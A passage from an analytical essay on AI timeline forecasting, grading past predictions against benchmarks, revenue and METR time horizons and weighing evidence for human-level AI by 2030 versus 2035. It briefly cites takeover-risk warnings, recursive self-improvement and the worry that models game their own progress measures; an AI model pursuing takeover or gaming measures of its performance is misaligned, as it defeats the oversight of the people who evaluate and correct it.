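| LiveCodeBench Pro, competition programming | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | most forecasters | 3 hours | reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | superforecasters | $90bn | $100bn by July 2026 |

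Todd's forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro were higher than most people's. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the panel's experts gave AI an even chance of reaching 55% on FrontierMath by 2027 and 75% by 2030. The time-horizon forecast soon looked too low. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey, run from 20 April to 11 May, in which the median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model.

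Todd gives two reasons for his misses. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, but he set many forecasts halfway between the old pace and the new one. He also judged gains in test scores by percentage points instead of ratios. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so an equal gain from 10% would reach 20%, not 12%.

Scores can't keep doubling near the top of the scale, but the odds of a right answer can. On FrontierMath the best score was 2% late in 2024 and about 40% a year later, which is five doublings of the odds. Continuing at that rate would have given about 90% by September 2026, close to the actual 94%. But the forecast depends on where the trend starts. OpenAI's o3 had already reached 24% before 2024 ended, and a trend starting from that score gives only 54% by September 2026.

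The largest miss was in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a long-standing problem, such as one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published its AI agents' solution to a Millennium Prize problem, with a computer-checked proof, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. Todd had given a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027. The panel's experts had given about a 10% chance by 2027 and, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a 60% chance by 2040.

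The heads of AI companies mostly erred in the opposite direction. Todd reckons that what they said would happen in six months took six to 18. In March 2025 Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Redwood Research interpreted this generously, as a claim about Anthropic alone, and concluded that it was still untrue seven months later. *2025 in AI predictions* marks Amodei's forecast false and one by Marcus, a sceptic, correct. Marcus had predicted that by the end of 2025 no single system would manage more than four of the tasks on a list he had drawn up for a bet.

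### How closely events have followed *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* contains enough dated numbers to score as a whole. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, compared how fast each measure had moved with the pace the scenario predicted. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace.

| Measure | In the scenario | What happened |
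|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software faults | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 | $18bn | about $20bn |
| Leading company worth $500bn | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | on a rising curve | 1.04 or 0.66 of the expected pace |

The time horizon has two results because the curve first published with the scenario contained a mistake. Progress almost exactly matched the curve the group's model actually implied, but was well behind the one first published. Computing power was mostly on schedule, except perhaps for the largest single training run.

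The speed-up that AI gave to software research was far behind the forecast. The graders explained in Second Thoughts that this was mainly because they had lowered their estimate of the starting point, which was how much AI was already helping in early 2025.

The measured pace also depends on the averaging method. Weighting all 15 predictions equally gives a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84%. The AI Futures Project preferred to average by category because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power and would have dominated the result.

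The scenario has AI advancing from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, which was 21 to 33 months away when the scenario came out. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those waits become 32 and 51 months, which would move these events to between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the authors put them between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

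In July Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note that newer data suggested about 75%, and in August the group gave a range of 70 to 90%. At 75%, the simple division gives August 2027 to December 2028. By September 2026 revenue was well ahead of the scenario. Todd compares the scenario's $38bn a year for the largest AI company with the roughly $65bn Anthropic was earning. The August grading also found that the scenario was clearly wrong about public concern over AI, which had not grown as the authors expected, and China had not merged its AI projects as it does in the story.

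The forecasters were grading their own work, but an outsider had graded the scenario earlier. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that the scores forecast for August 2025 had roughly been reached by the start of October, and called the scenario about a month late. A commenter pointed out that the forecast had looked only four months ahead, so a month's delay meant progress was 20 to 25% slower. Another commenter put the shortfall at a third or more, since some of the scores relied on several attempts at each problem or came from a revised version of the test. If progress stays a quarter slower, the delay will grow to five months by January 2027.

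The 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which predicted AGI by 2027, was also graded in *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026). The scorecard rated three of the essay's main predictions as on track, one as wrong (that freely available models would fade), two as open and two as too early to judge. The grader wrote down what evidence would reverse each verdict, which makes the next grading harder to bias.

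### Carrying the scores over to AGI

If most forecasters underestimated AI progress over 18 months, their AGI dates may also be too late. The panel that misjudged the time horizon in spring 2026 also gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, with a median date of 2050 if it did. The panel defined AGI as AI that could outperform a professional in the top tenth at nearly all non-physical work. Someone who accepts the inference would make the median date much earlier than 2050.

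The December 2024 survey provides a rough check on whether the size of forecasters' error on one question applies to another. Its respondents expected AI to take about 30 years to solve a problem of the Millennium Prize kind, but it took 21 months, about a seventeenth of that time. They expected HLMI in 18 years. If they had overestimated that wait by the same factor, HLMI would have arrived around the start of 2026. It didn't, so the size of the first error can't be applied directly to the HLMI forecast. The respondents also got the order wrong, because they expected HLMI to come 12 years before the mathematical result.

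Correcting the company leaders' dates is difficult for a similar reason. A predicted six months turned into as many as 18, so the correction could be to add up to a year or to multiply by up to three. Hassabis's two to three years would become at most four years under the first rule and at most nine under the second. Six-month forecasts can't show which rule is better, because both rules give the same result for them.

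A second check is whether more accurate forecasters hold different views of the distant future. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the settled questions and views of the risks to humanity by 2100. Epoch AI found something similar among its 421 forecasters. The half who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted higher test scores than the others did, but the two groups were about equally accurate over 2025, with those who expected HLMI later doing slightly better.

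One reason is that the two camps disagree more about what test scores mean than about what the scores will be. Epoch AI contrasts Lifland with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who expects AGI to take decades. Erdil can expect the same scores as Lifland and still give a much later date, because he thinks the scores measure little of what AGI needs. High scores in 2026 are therefore not evidence against Erdil's reasoning, though they do show that people who doubted AI would reach them were wrong.

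A forecaster can also be right about how AI will progress but wrong about how long it will take. In a 2020 report, Cotra correctly predicted that AI would improve mainly through more computing power, and was roughly right about how steadily that power would grow. But according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the report's central date, in the 2050s, is about twenty years too late.

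The superforecasters' reputation also comes from short-term questions. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study in which they judged events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. That is a large advantage, but it isn't evidence of accuracy over 30 years. Good forecasters can also do worse when the type of question changes. AI forecasting systems now match the best people on ordinary questions, but Astral Codex Ten reports that they did significantly worse when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago on conditional questions.

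### Tests, jobs and growth

Critics of early dates say forecasters' accurate predictions have been about the wrong things. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that METR's best-known graph counts a task as within reach if the AI succeeds half the time, and that all the tasks involve software. An AI that succeeds half the time on programming tasks that take a person 16 hours can't necessarily do most of what a person does in 16 hours.

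Naam quantifies the gap between real work and tests. In real work inside the companies, AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after a correction for badly posed tasks, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Time horizons estimated from general test scores were 33 to 41 times longer. That gap is a little over five doublings, so if it stays fixed and time horizons double every four months, real work would trail the tests by less than two years. If the gap keeps widening, time horizons are growing more slowly in real work than on tests, and the delay will keep growing.

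AI has had small effects on the economy, as most forecasters expected. Todd wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would carry on as normal for a while, and it has. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania accepts that the people who predicted rapid improvement were right, and finds the absence of growth and job losses more puzzling as a result.

The absence of an AI-driven jump in economic growth by 2026 is weaker evidence against anyone's AGI date than it seems, because nearly everyone predicted it, whether their dates were early or late. In *How fast is AI going to develop?*, Klement describes a 2026 survey of economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and the public. They expected moderate progress in AI up to 2030 to add only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to annual growth. Even if progress were rapid, only people from the AI industry expected growth above 4%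 a year.

Jobs are a poor guide to AI's abilities. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that within five years computers would read medical scans so well that radiology would no longer be a profession. According to Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), the number of radiologists is projected to grow by about 26%. Hinton now says he was far too early, because cheaper readings led hospitals to do more scans and because he based his picture of the job on one former student who only read scans. About a hundred AI systems for reading scans have federal approval, so his prediction was much closer on ability than on employment. A forecast that defines AGI by its effects on work could also fail even if the machines did everything the forecaster expected.

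### Which questions have settled

The settled questions are not a fair sample of what AGI requires. A forecasting question has to be one that a test or a company's accounts can settle within a few years, which favours programming and mathematics over running an office. Companies also train their models to do well on popular tests. Epoch AI notes that some people's whole job is to raise the SWE-bench score.

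The misses are also correlated. MATH, the Olympiad, FrontierMath and the Millennium problem all concern mathematics, and AI's rapid gains on them probably have much the same cause. Someone who failed to foresee reasoning models would get all four wrong, and scoring them as independent would count one mistake four times.

Grading only the settled questions can also mislead. A forecast of 2020 fails once 2020 ends without the event, but a forecast of 2066 can fail before 2066 only if the event happens early. In 2016, experts gave 2066 as the date when AI would prove theorems fit for the best mathematics journals. Alexander could not yet grade that forecast in 2023, and the survey looked well balanced. Judging by the open problems AI has solved since, the date was about forty years too late. Anyone grading the survey today would find a bias toward late dates that nobody could see in 2023, and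 some of the dates still open may be just as wrong.

### Revenue and solved problems

The best reply to these objections comes from results outside the tests. Customers pay for AI because it helps with their own messy work, and revenue has beaten nearly every forecast. Epoch AI's respondents, who expected faster near-term progress than almost anyone, forecast that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would reach a combined revenue of $16bn a year by the end of 2025, but they reached $30.4bn. Training on the test can't inflate revenue, so these results make it hard to argue that AI is improving only on tests.

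But revenue doesn't measure how close AI is to replacing anyone. A company will pay for a tool that makes its programmers faster whether or not the tool could ever work without them. $100bn is only about a thousandth of the world's output. Todd's revenue forecast, $225bn by the end of 2026, may also prove too high.

The solved mathematical problems rebut a different objection, that AI does well only when somebody already knows the answer. Todd had expected a wide gap between hard exam questions and new discoveries, but it turned out to be narrow. That should lead anyone to expect AI to do original research sooner. It is weaker evidence about work such as managing a project, where a computer can't check the result as it can check a proof.

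A settled question is most informative about an AGI date when the definition of AGI includes the skill it tested. The superforecasters' 2060 date was for a system that could, among other things, answer questions across many fields. They had given AI only a 7.2% chance of reaching the MMLU score it went on to reach, which is a direct reason to think 2060 is too late. Their low forecast for the Olympiad is weaker evidence, because none of the four tests in the definition requires a gold medal in mathematics.

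The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. According to Hadshar, the superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI experts 9%, though only five experts answered. If Bostrom does affirm it, the superforecasters' Brier score on the question will be 0.98 and the experts' 0.83; otherwise both will be below 0.01.

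## Choosing between 2030 and 2035

Forecasts of 2030 and 2035 differ mostly because of a few assumptions about how fast AI's abilities will grow, how much ability human-level work requires, and whether the money and hardware behind the growth will last. A reader can write down these assumptions and vary them.

### From three hours to a working year

The time horizon gives the simplest way to calculate a date. In April 2026, as Todd notes, it reached three hours at 80% success. Suppose this horizon doubles every *d* months, and an AI company could do without its programmers once it reached *R* hours. The wait from April 2026 would be

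*d* × log₂(*R*/3) months

A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 9.4 doublings from three hours. Three working years are 11 doublings away. Kokotajlo has used each as his requirement for an Automated Coder.

| Doubling time | One working year | Three working years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | around the start of 2029 | mid-2029 |
| 4 months | mid-2029 | around the end of 2029 |
| 7 months | late 2031 | late 2032 |

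The doubling time matters more than the requirement. Lengthening the doubling time from four months to seven postpones the one-year date by 28 months, while tripling the requirement postpones it by six months at the faster rate and 11 at the slower one.

METR originally estimated a doubling time of seven months. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) puts the recent pace at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every three and a half months. Growth since April may have been slower than either. Todd forecast a horizon of six hours by the end of 2026 and in October still thought that was on track, which would mean one doubling in the eight months after April. But the April model was probably ahead of the trend. Claude Opus 4.5, released late in 2025, had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Going from 27 minutes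 to six hours in about 13 months would mean doubling every three and a half months. This comparison is rough because METR changed some of its tasks during that time.

These dates are for coding, and human-level AI should come later. In April 2026, Kokotajlo estimated that TED-AI would arrive about one year after the Automated Coder, and Lifland estimated about three. Adding those gaps to the dates in the one-year column gives mid-2030 to mid-2032 with a four-month doubling time, and late 2032 to late 2034 with a seven-month one. The choice between 2030 and 2035 therefore depends largely on which doubling time is right.

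Errors in measuring the horizon matter less. METR's figures for how long people take on each task are uncertain, and *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for this. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that moves the date by only five months if the doubling time is four months. The doubling time itself changed by less than 10% in every version. It could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, whose times would make those tasks look shorter than they are for a typical programmer.

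The same proportional increase in task length is harder for AI at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises between two minutes and 30 minutes of human time. Extending a horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours. Some of the earlier growth in the 80% horizon may have come from this easier range, which the best models had passed by April 2026.

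### What the arithmetic leaves out

There may be no time horizon at which AI can replace programmers. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt estimated that by March 2026 AI could succeed half the time on some software tasks that would take a person between a month and several years. These tasks needed few new ideas, and a computer could easily check the results. By this estimate, AI may already have passed a time horizon of one working year on such tasks, at 50% success, yet AI companies still needed their programmers.

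Greenblatt tried AI on two software projects that would each take people 3 to 30 years of work, and it completed what looked like 3 to 12 months' worth. On a hard AI research task, the same setup made a few days' to a little over a week's worth of progress. It was poor at finding ideas and deciding which to pursue, and spent most of its time on small adjustments.

The trend may also steepen. On tasks that are easy to check, an AI can write its own tests and keep working until it passes them. If it could always notice and fix its mistakes, no task would be too long for it, so Greenblatt expects each doubling to become easier beyond some point. Greenblatt had expected horizons on easily checked tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but they turned out to be about 20 times as long.

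The trend could bend downward because companies have been rapidly increasing the share of computing power they spend on reinforcement learning. *METR Time Horizons* expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once that share is large, though it still gives a median of three years to AGI. Cost could slow growth too. In January 2026, 80,000 Hours noted that some AI agents cost about as much per hour as a human software engineer, so giving them ten times longer to think was uneconomical. But prices have fallen fast. OpenAI spent $4,500 a question to pass a difficult reasoning test in late 2024, and a year later it matched the result for $11 a question.

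Coding is also only one part of cognitive work. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving exponentially on some tasks but did worse on work that needed judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

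Naam's figures show how much this could matter for the date. At OpenAI, the 80% horizon on real work was about 16 minutes in October 2026. Starting from there instead of from METR's three hours gives these dates:

| Doubling time | One working year | Three working years |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | early 2031 | August 2031 |
| 7 months | April 2034 | March 2035 |

So someone who trusts the fast doubling time can still get a date after 2030. Someone who trusts neither that doubling time nor the tests gets about 2035, even before allowing for other kinds of work. Naam would choose an even later date, because the horizon on real work has been growing more slowly than the forecasts project. In the spring, Greenblatt thought the gap between METR's tasks and typical work at AI companies was only two- or threefold and not growing quickly. If the gap is now more than 30-fold, either it widened very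 fast or the two estimates were measuring different things.

### Why 2028 to 2032 may be decisive

The AI industry has grown quickly by taking chips, electricity and skilled staff from the rest of the economy. 80,000 Hours argues that at current rates AI will be using a huge fraction of all three by 2032, leaving little more to take. By then, the next models could cost $1 trillion or even $10 trillion each to train, and investors would want strong evidence that AI was about to replace human labour on a massive scale. Without that evidence, progress would continue, but it would depend on building chip factories and making chips more efficient, which takes longer than buying existing chips.

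Revenue shows roughly when the growth has to slow. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue was $100bn a year by July 2026. It would equal today's world output by mid-2032 if it kept growing at the 2024 rate, around the end of 2030 at the 2025 rate, and late in 2029 at the early 2026 rate. Growth must slow well before these dates unless AI makes the world economy grow enormously.

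The effect on the chance of arrival depends on how progress responds to inputs. Suppose each doubling of inputs adds equally to the chance of human-level AI. Inputs grow fourfold a year until the end of 2030, which is two doublings a year, and then double only once every 18 months, a third as often. If the chance was 15% a year before the slowdown, it falls to about 5% a year afterwards. Here is the forecast as of January 2027, compared with one in which growth never slows. All the numbers are invented.

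| | Yearly chance to 2030 | Yearly chance afterwards | Arrival by end of 2030 | 2031–2035 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth continues | 15% | 15% | 48% | 29% | 23% |
| Growth slows | 15% | 5% | 48% | 12% | 40% |

The slowdown does not affect the chance of arrival by 2030, but it moves more than half of the probability for 2031 to 2035 to later dates. If human-level AI had not arrived by January 2031, the median would be spring 2035 without the slowdown and mid-2044 with it. If this argument is right, a median of 2035 reflects a mix of early and much later arrival dates, and the years around 2035 are not especially likely themselves.

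In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten in June 2026, Scott Alexander gave a 25% chance that AI would be intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge jobs by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. If each date means the end of the year, the chance of AI reaching that level in a given year, if it hasn't already, is about 17% until the end of 2027 and about 6% afterwards. That implies a 37% chance by the end of 2030, 16% from 2031 to 2035 and 47% later. One of his reasons for later dates is a worldwide shortage of computing power, which he expects around 2028.

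Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, accepts in BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) that the pace cannot last indefinitely, but he sees no evidence that it will slow within four years. The argument for a slowdown also leaves out AI's own contribution to research. If AI can do the research, better software might make up for some of the missing chips. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that progress can speed up without faster growth in training compute, though researchers also need chips for experiments. Alexander says nobody knows whether progress would fizzle out or become extremely fast if there were far more research talent than computing power.

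### The case for later dates

People who expect AI to take longer often point to continual learning, the ability to keep improving while doing a job. A new employee gets much better in the first few months, while an AI model reaches its limit quickly. 80,000 Hours saw little progress on this during 2025, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made it central to his scepticism. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) observed that companies were paying for training environments to teach models skills such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He thought this approach made little sense if AI was about to learn the way people do.

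Reliability is another reason. Opus 4.5 had a 50% success rate on tasks of nearly five hours, but it reached 80% only on tasks of up to 27 minutes, about one-eleventh as long. If the 80% limit doubled every four months, it would take about 14 months to reach nearly five hours. Work in which mistakes are serious needs a success rate much higher than 80%, which AI would take longer still to reach on tasks of that length.

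Patel also observed that models were becoming impressive as fast as people who expected human-level AI early had predicted, but were becoming useful only at the slower rate predicted by those who expected it later. Naam's figures from OpenAI and Google support this.

AI research involves much more than coding. 80,000 Hours notes that most people at AI companies are not software engineers, so even free, instant coding might speed up research only modestly before something else held it back. Greenblatt adds that most experiments at AI companies are either expensive to check or require judgement to design and interpret. AI's judgement was improving much more slowly than its ability to work alone, possibly because judgement depends on pretraining, where progress is perhaps two to three times slower than in AI overall. At the early 2026 rate of progress, AI was at least several years from matching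 top researchers at getting results from expensive experiments.

Some of the people who held these views have since moved.

| Forecaster | Earlier position | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Patel | early 2026: superintelligence at least most of a decade away | November 2026: by 2030, possibly in 2027 |
| Ryan Greenblatt | August 2025: about 15% chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 | spring 2026: just under 30% |
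| Ege Erdil | AGI about 30 years away | November 2026: full automation in 2040 (median) |
| Gary Marcus | decades away | 2026: not this decade |
| Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer | decades away, if ever | 2025: about ten years away |
| Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor | no date | 2026: still no date |

80,000 Hours, citing a 2025 article by Helen Toner, reports that two leading sceptics, Marcus and LeCun, had both come to expect an AI that could replace a human worker in about ten years. That would be about 2035.

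Erdil's latest figures come from a conversation with Kokotajlo in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would improve itself so fast that it surpassed every human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Combining Erdil's 20% with the 2040 median suggests a chance of about 10% a year until 2029 and 4% a year afterwards, although the two figures refer to different milestones. The old "30 years" figure comes from the title of another podcast episode, so it is only a rough guide to how far Erdil has moved.

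Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists who argue that AI is a "normal technology", are mainly forecasting its effects on society. In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), Narayanan said their view holds unless a sudden break occurs, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI with little human help. He added that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. He could be right about jobs even if human-level AI arrives in 2030. Alexander, for example, gives only a 50% chance that AI will be doing half of knowledge jobs within ten years of becoming able to do 90% of them. Kapoor said in November that the models' weakness on METR's open-ended tasks did not surprise him.

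Every forecaster in the table who changed a date moved it earlier. This is useful evidence, because people who had publicly doubted early dates risked their reputations by accepting them. But they were all reacting to much the same news, and someone who has changed their mind has more reason to publish a new forecast.

### The case for dates before 2030

Patel changed his mind in about three months. Patel (2026) argues in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI will soon do to its own field what it did to mathematics, where it went from struggling with school competitions to solving a Millennium Prize problem in two years. Critics, including Ord, reply that AI can prove theorems but has shown little sign of asking deep questions or opening new fields. Patel thinks this matters much less for AI research, because mathematicians want to understand why something is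 true, while an AI company mostly wants to know whether a new method makes its models better.

Patel still thinks models can't learn on the job, but he now expects AI to become good enough at AI research to solve that problem itself. In Patel (2026), *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he says GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but cannot be his video editor. He thinks that if AI research speeds up enough, a single year could bring as much progress as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and the resulting systems could do that kind of job too.

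This depends on whether AI can measure its own progress. A reader, Cindy Wu, objected that most of the work in making AGI is turning vague goals into measures that a model can't game. Patel replied that good measures already exist, including how well a model predicts unseen text and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also paid for a study of training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. It found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did, and that the data had improved mostly through better filtering and artificial examples. AI researchers can do both without expertise in other fields.

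Patel is right that AI research has measures of success, but Greenblatt objects that they can be expensive to obtain. An AI can test mathematical proofs or small programs thousands of times a day, while a new training method may need an expensive experiment before anyone knows if it works. If researchers can reliably predict the results of large experiments from small ones, Patel's comparison with mathematics is good. If they can't, AI will have to be as good as the best researchers at choosing which experiments to run, an ability Greenblatt thought was years away.

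Recent evidence from inside the companies favours Patel. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. METR's researchers saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress, according to The Indian Express, although their analysis was among the material Anthropic removed. Anthropic also had a motive to look fast, because it was about to sell its shares to the public, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it depends on them for access.

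Christiano used to expect a long wait, but his forecast is now among the earliest. In an interview that Patel published in 2023, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, he gave a 15% chance by 2030 and 40% by 2040. In November 2026 he told Patel there was "maybe a 1/3 chance that we have superintelligence within one year" if development did not slow, as quoted in Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026). That is about twice the probability he once gave for the whole period up to 2030, though the summary of the older interview doesn't define the milestone, so the two forecasts may not be exactly comparable.

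He gave two main reasons. The first was how well AI had done at research in mathematics and computer science. He argued that AI made more mathematical advances in October 2026 alone than had been made in the previous decade. Machine learning research is messier and needs more computing power, but companies are investing far more in automating it. The second reason was that METR and Anthropic had reported faster progress.

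Christiano is calling for a slowdown, and an early date helps his case. That motive alone does not explain why his dates moved earlier, because in 2023 he already worried about an AI takeover and gave much later dates. In the lectures published as Christiano (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he said there was a high risk of a takeover within three years, and that any number put on that risk was a subjective opinion.

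If a one-in-three chance applied every year, superintelligence would have about an 80% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. Christiano did not make that claim, and the figure is probably higher than his forecast implies, because a year without superintelligence should lower his estimate for the next. Lifland and colleagues' forecast for 2027 is similar to his and relies on the same METR report, so the two forecasts are not independent support for an early date.

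### If companies or governments slow down

Christiano and the AI Futures Project both assume that no one deliberately slows AI down. That is no longer a safe assumption, because in September 2026 Amodei called on AI companies to slow down together. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, opposed it.

A short pause would change the forecast less than many people might expect. In the example with a 15% chance each year, a pause that ruled out arrival during 2028 would lower the chance by the end of 2030 from 48% to 39%. A one-in-four chance of such a pause would make it about 45%. A ban from 2028 through 2030 would lower the chance to 15%. Someone who expects rapid progress but thinks a long ban is likely could therefore reasonably give 2035 as their date.

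The delay might also be shorter than the pause. Factories would keep making chips unless the agreement covered them too, so companies could resume with much more computing power. Christiano worries that someone could steal a dangerous model from a company that had stopped to make it safe, and continue developing it.

### Observations due in 2027 and 2028

Assuming no deliberate slowdown, the evidence favours a median date for TED-AI nearer 2030 than 2035. The fast doubling time fits the past year's growth better than the slow one does, and METR found that AI is already speeding up AI research. Naam's data from real work are the best reason to choose a later date. The forecast is uncertain enough that results from the next two years should change it.

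Suppose someone thinks human-level AI has a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, a 20% chance of arriving in the next five years and a 30% chance of arriving later. In October 2027 they check whether the 80% horizon on real work at OpenAI has reached two hours, which would mean it had doubled every four months for a year. They put the chance of this at 60% if human-level AI will arrive by 2030, 40% if it will arrive between 2031 and 2035, and 20% if later. Multiplying each starting probability by the matching chance gives 30%, 8% and 6%, or 44% in total. If the horizon has reached two hours, they divide each of those three results by 44%, and their forecast becomes 68%, 18% and 14%. If it hasn't, the same method gives 36%, 21% and 43%.

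The probability that human-level AI arrives between 2031 and 2035 hardly changes in either case. Most news about the speed of AI progress moves probability between earlier and later dates, and only a few results make this middle period more likely. The shifts below are judgements, and each assumes that the forecaster did not already expect the result.

| Observation | By 2030 | 2031–2035 | Later |
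|---|---|---|---|
| April 2027: METR's 80% horizon is about 24 hours, as a four-month doubling time predicts | up | down slightly | down |
| April 2027: it is about 10 hours, as a seven-month doubling time predicts | down | up | up slightly |
| October 2027: the 80% horizon on real work at OpenAI is two hours or more | up | little change | down |
| October 2027: it is still under 30 minutes | down a lot | little change | up a lot |
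| During 2027: METR's staff find AI-designed tests useful | up | little change | down |
| During 2027: AI can beat any game on the Steam store and fold laundry at roughly human speed, as Erdil expects | up slightly | little change | down slightly |
| During 2027: an AI keeps improving for months in the same office job | up a lot | down slightly | down a lot |
| End of 2027: a Superhuman AI Researcher exists | up a lot | down | down a lot |
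| End of 2027: nothing close to one exists, with no slowdown | down | up slightly | up |
| March 2028: OpenAI meets its goal of an automated AI researcher | up | down slightly | down |
| Mid-2028: OpenAI and Anthropic together earn less than $400bn a year, meaning revenue has less than doubled each year | down | down slightly | up |
| During 2028: a shortage of chips or power slows the improvement of new models | down | down slightly | up |
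| By the end of 2028: the leading countries agree to a binding slowdown of a few years | down a lot | up | up |
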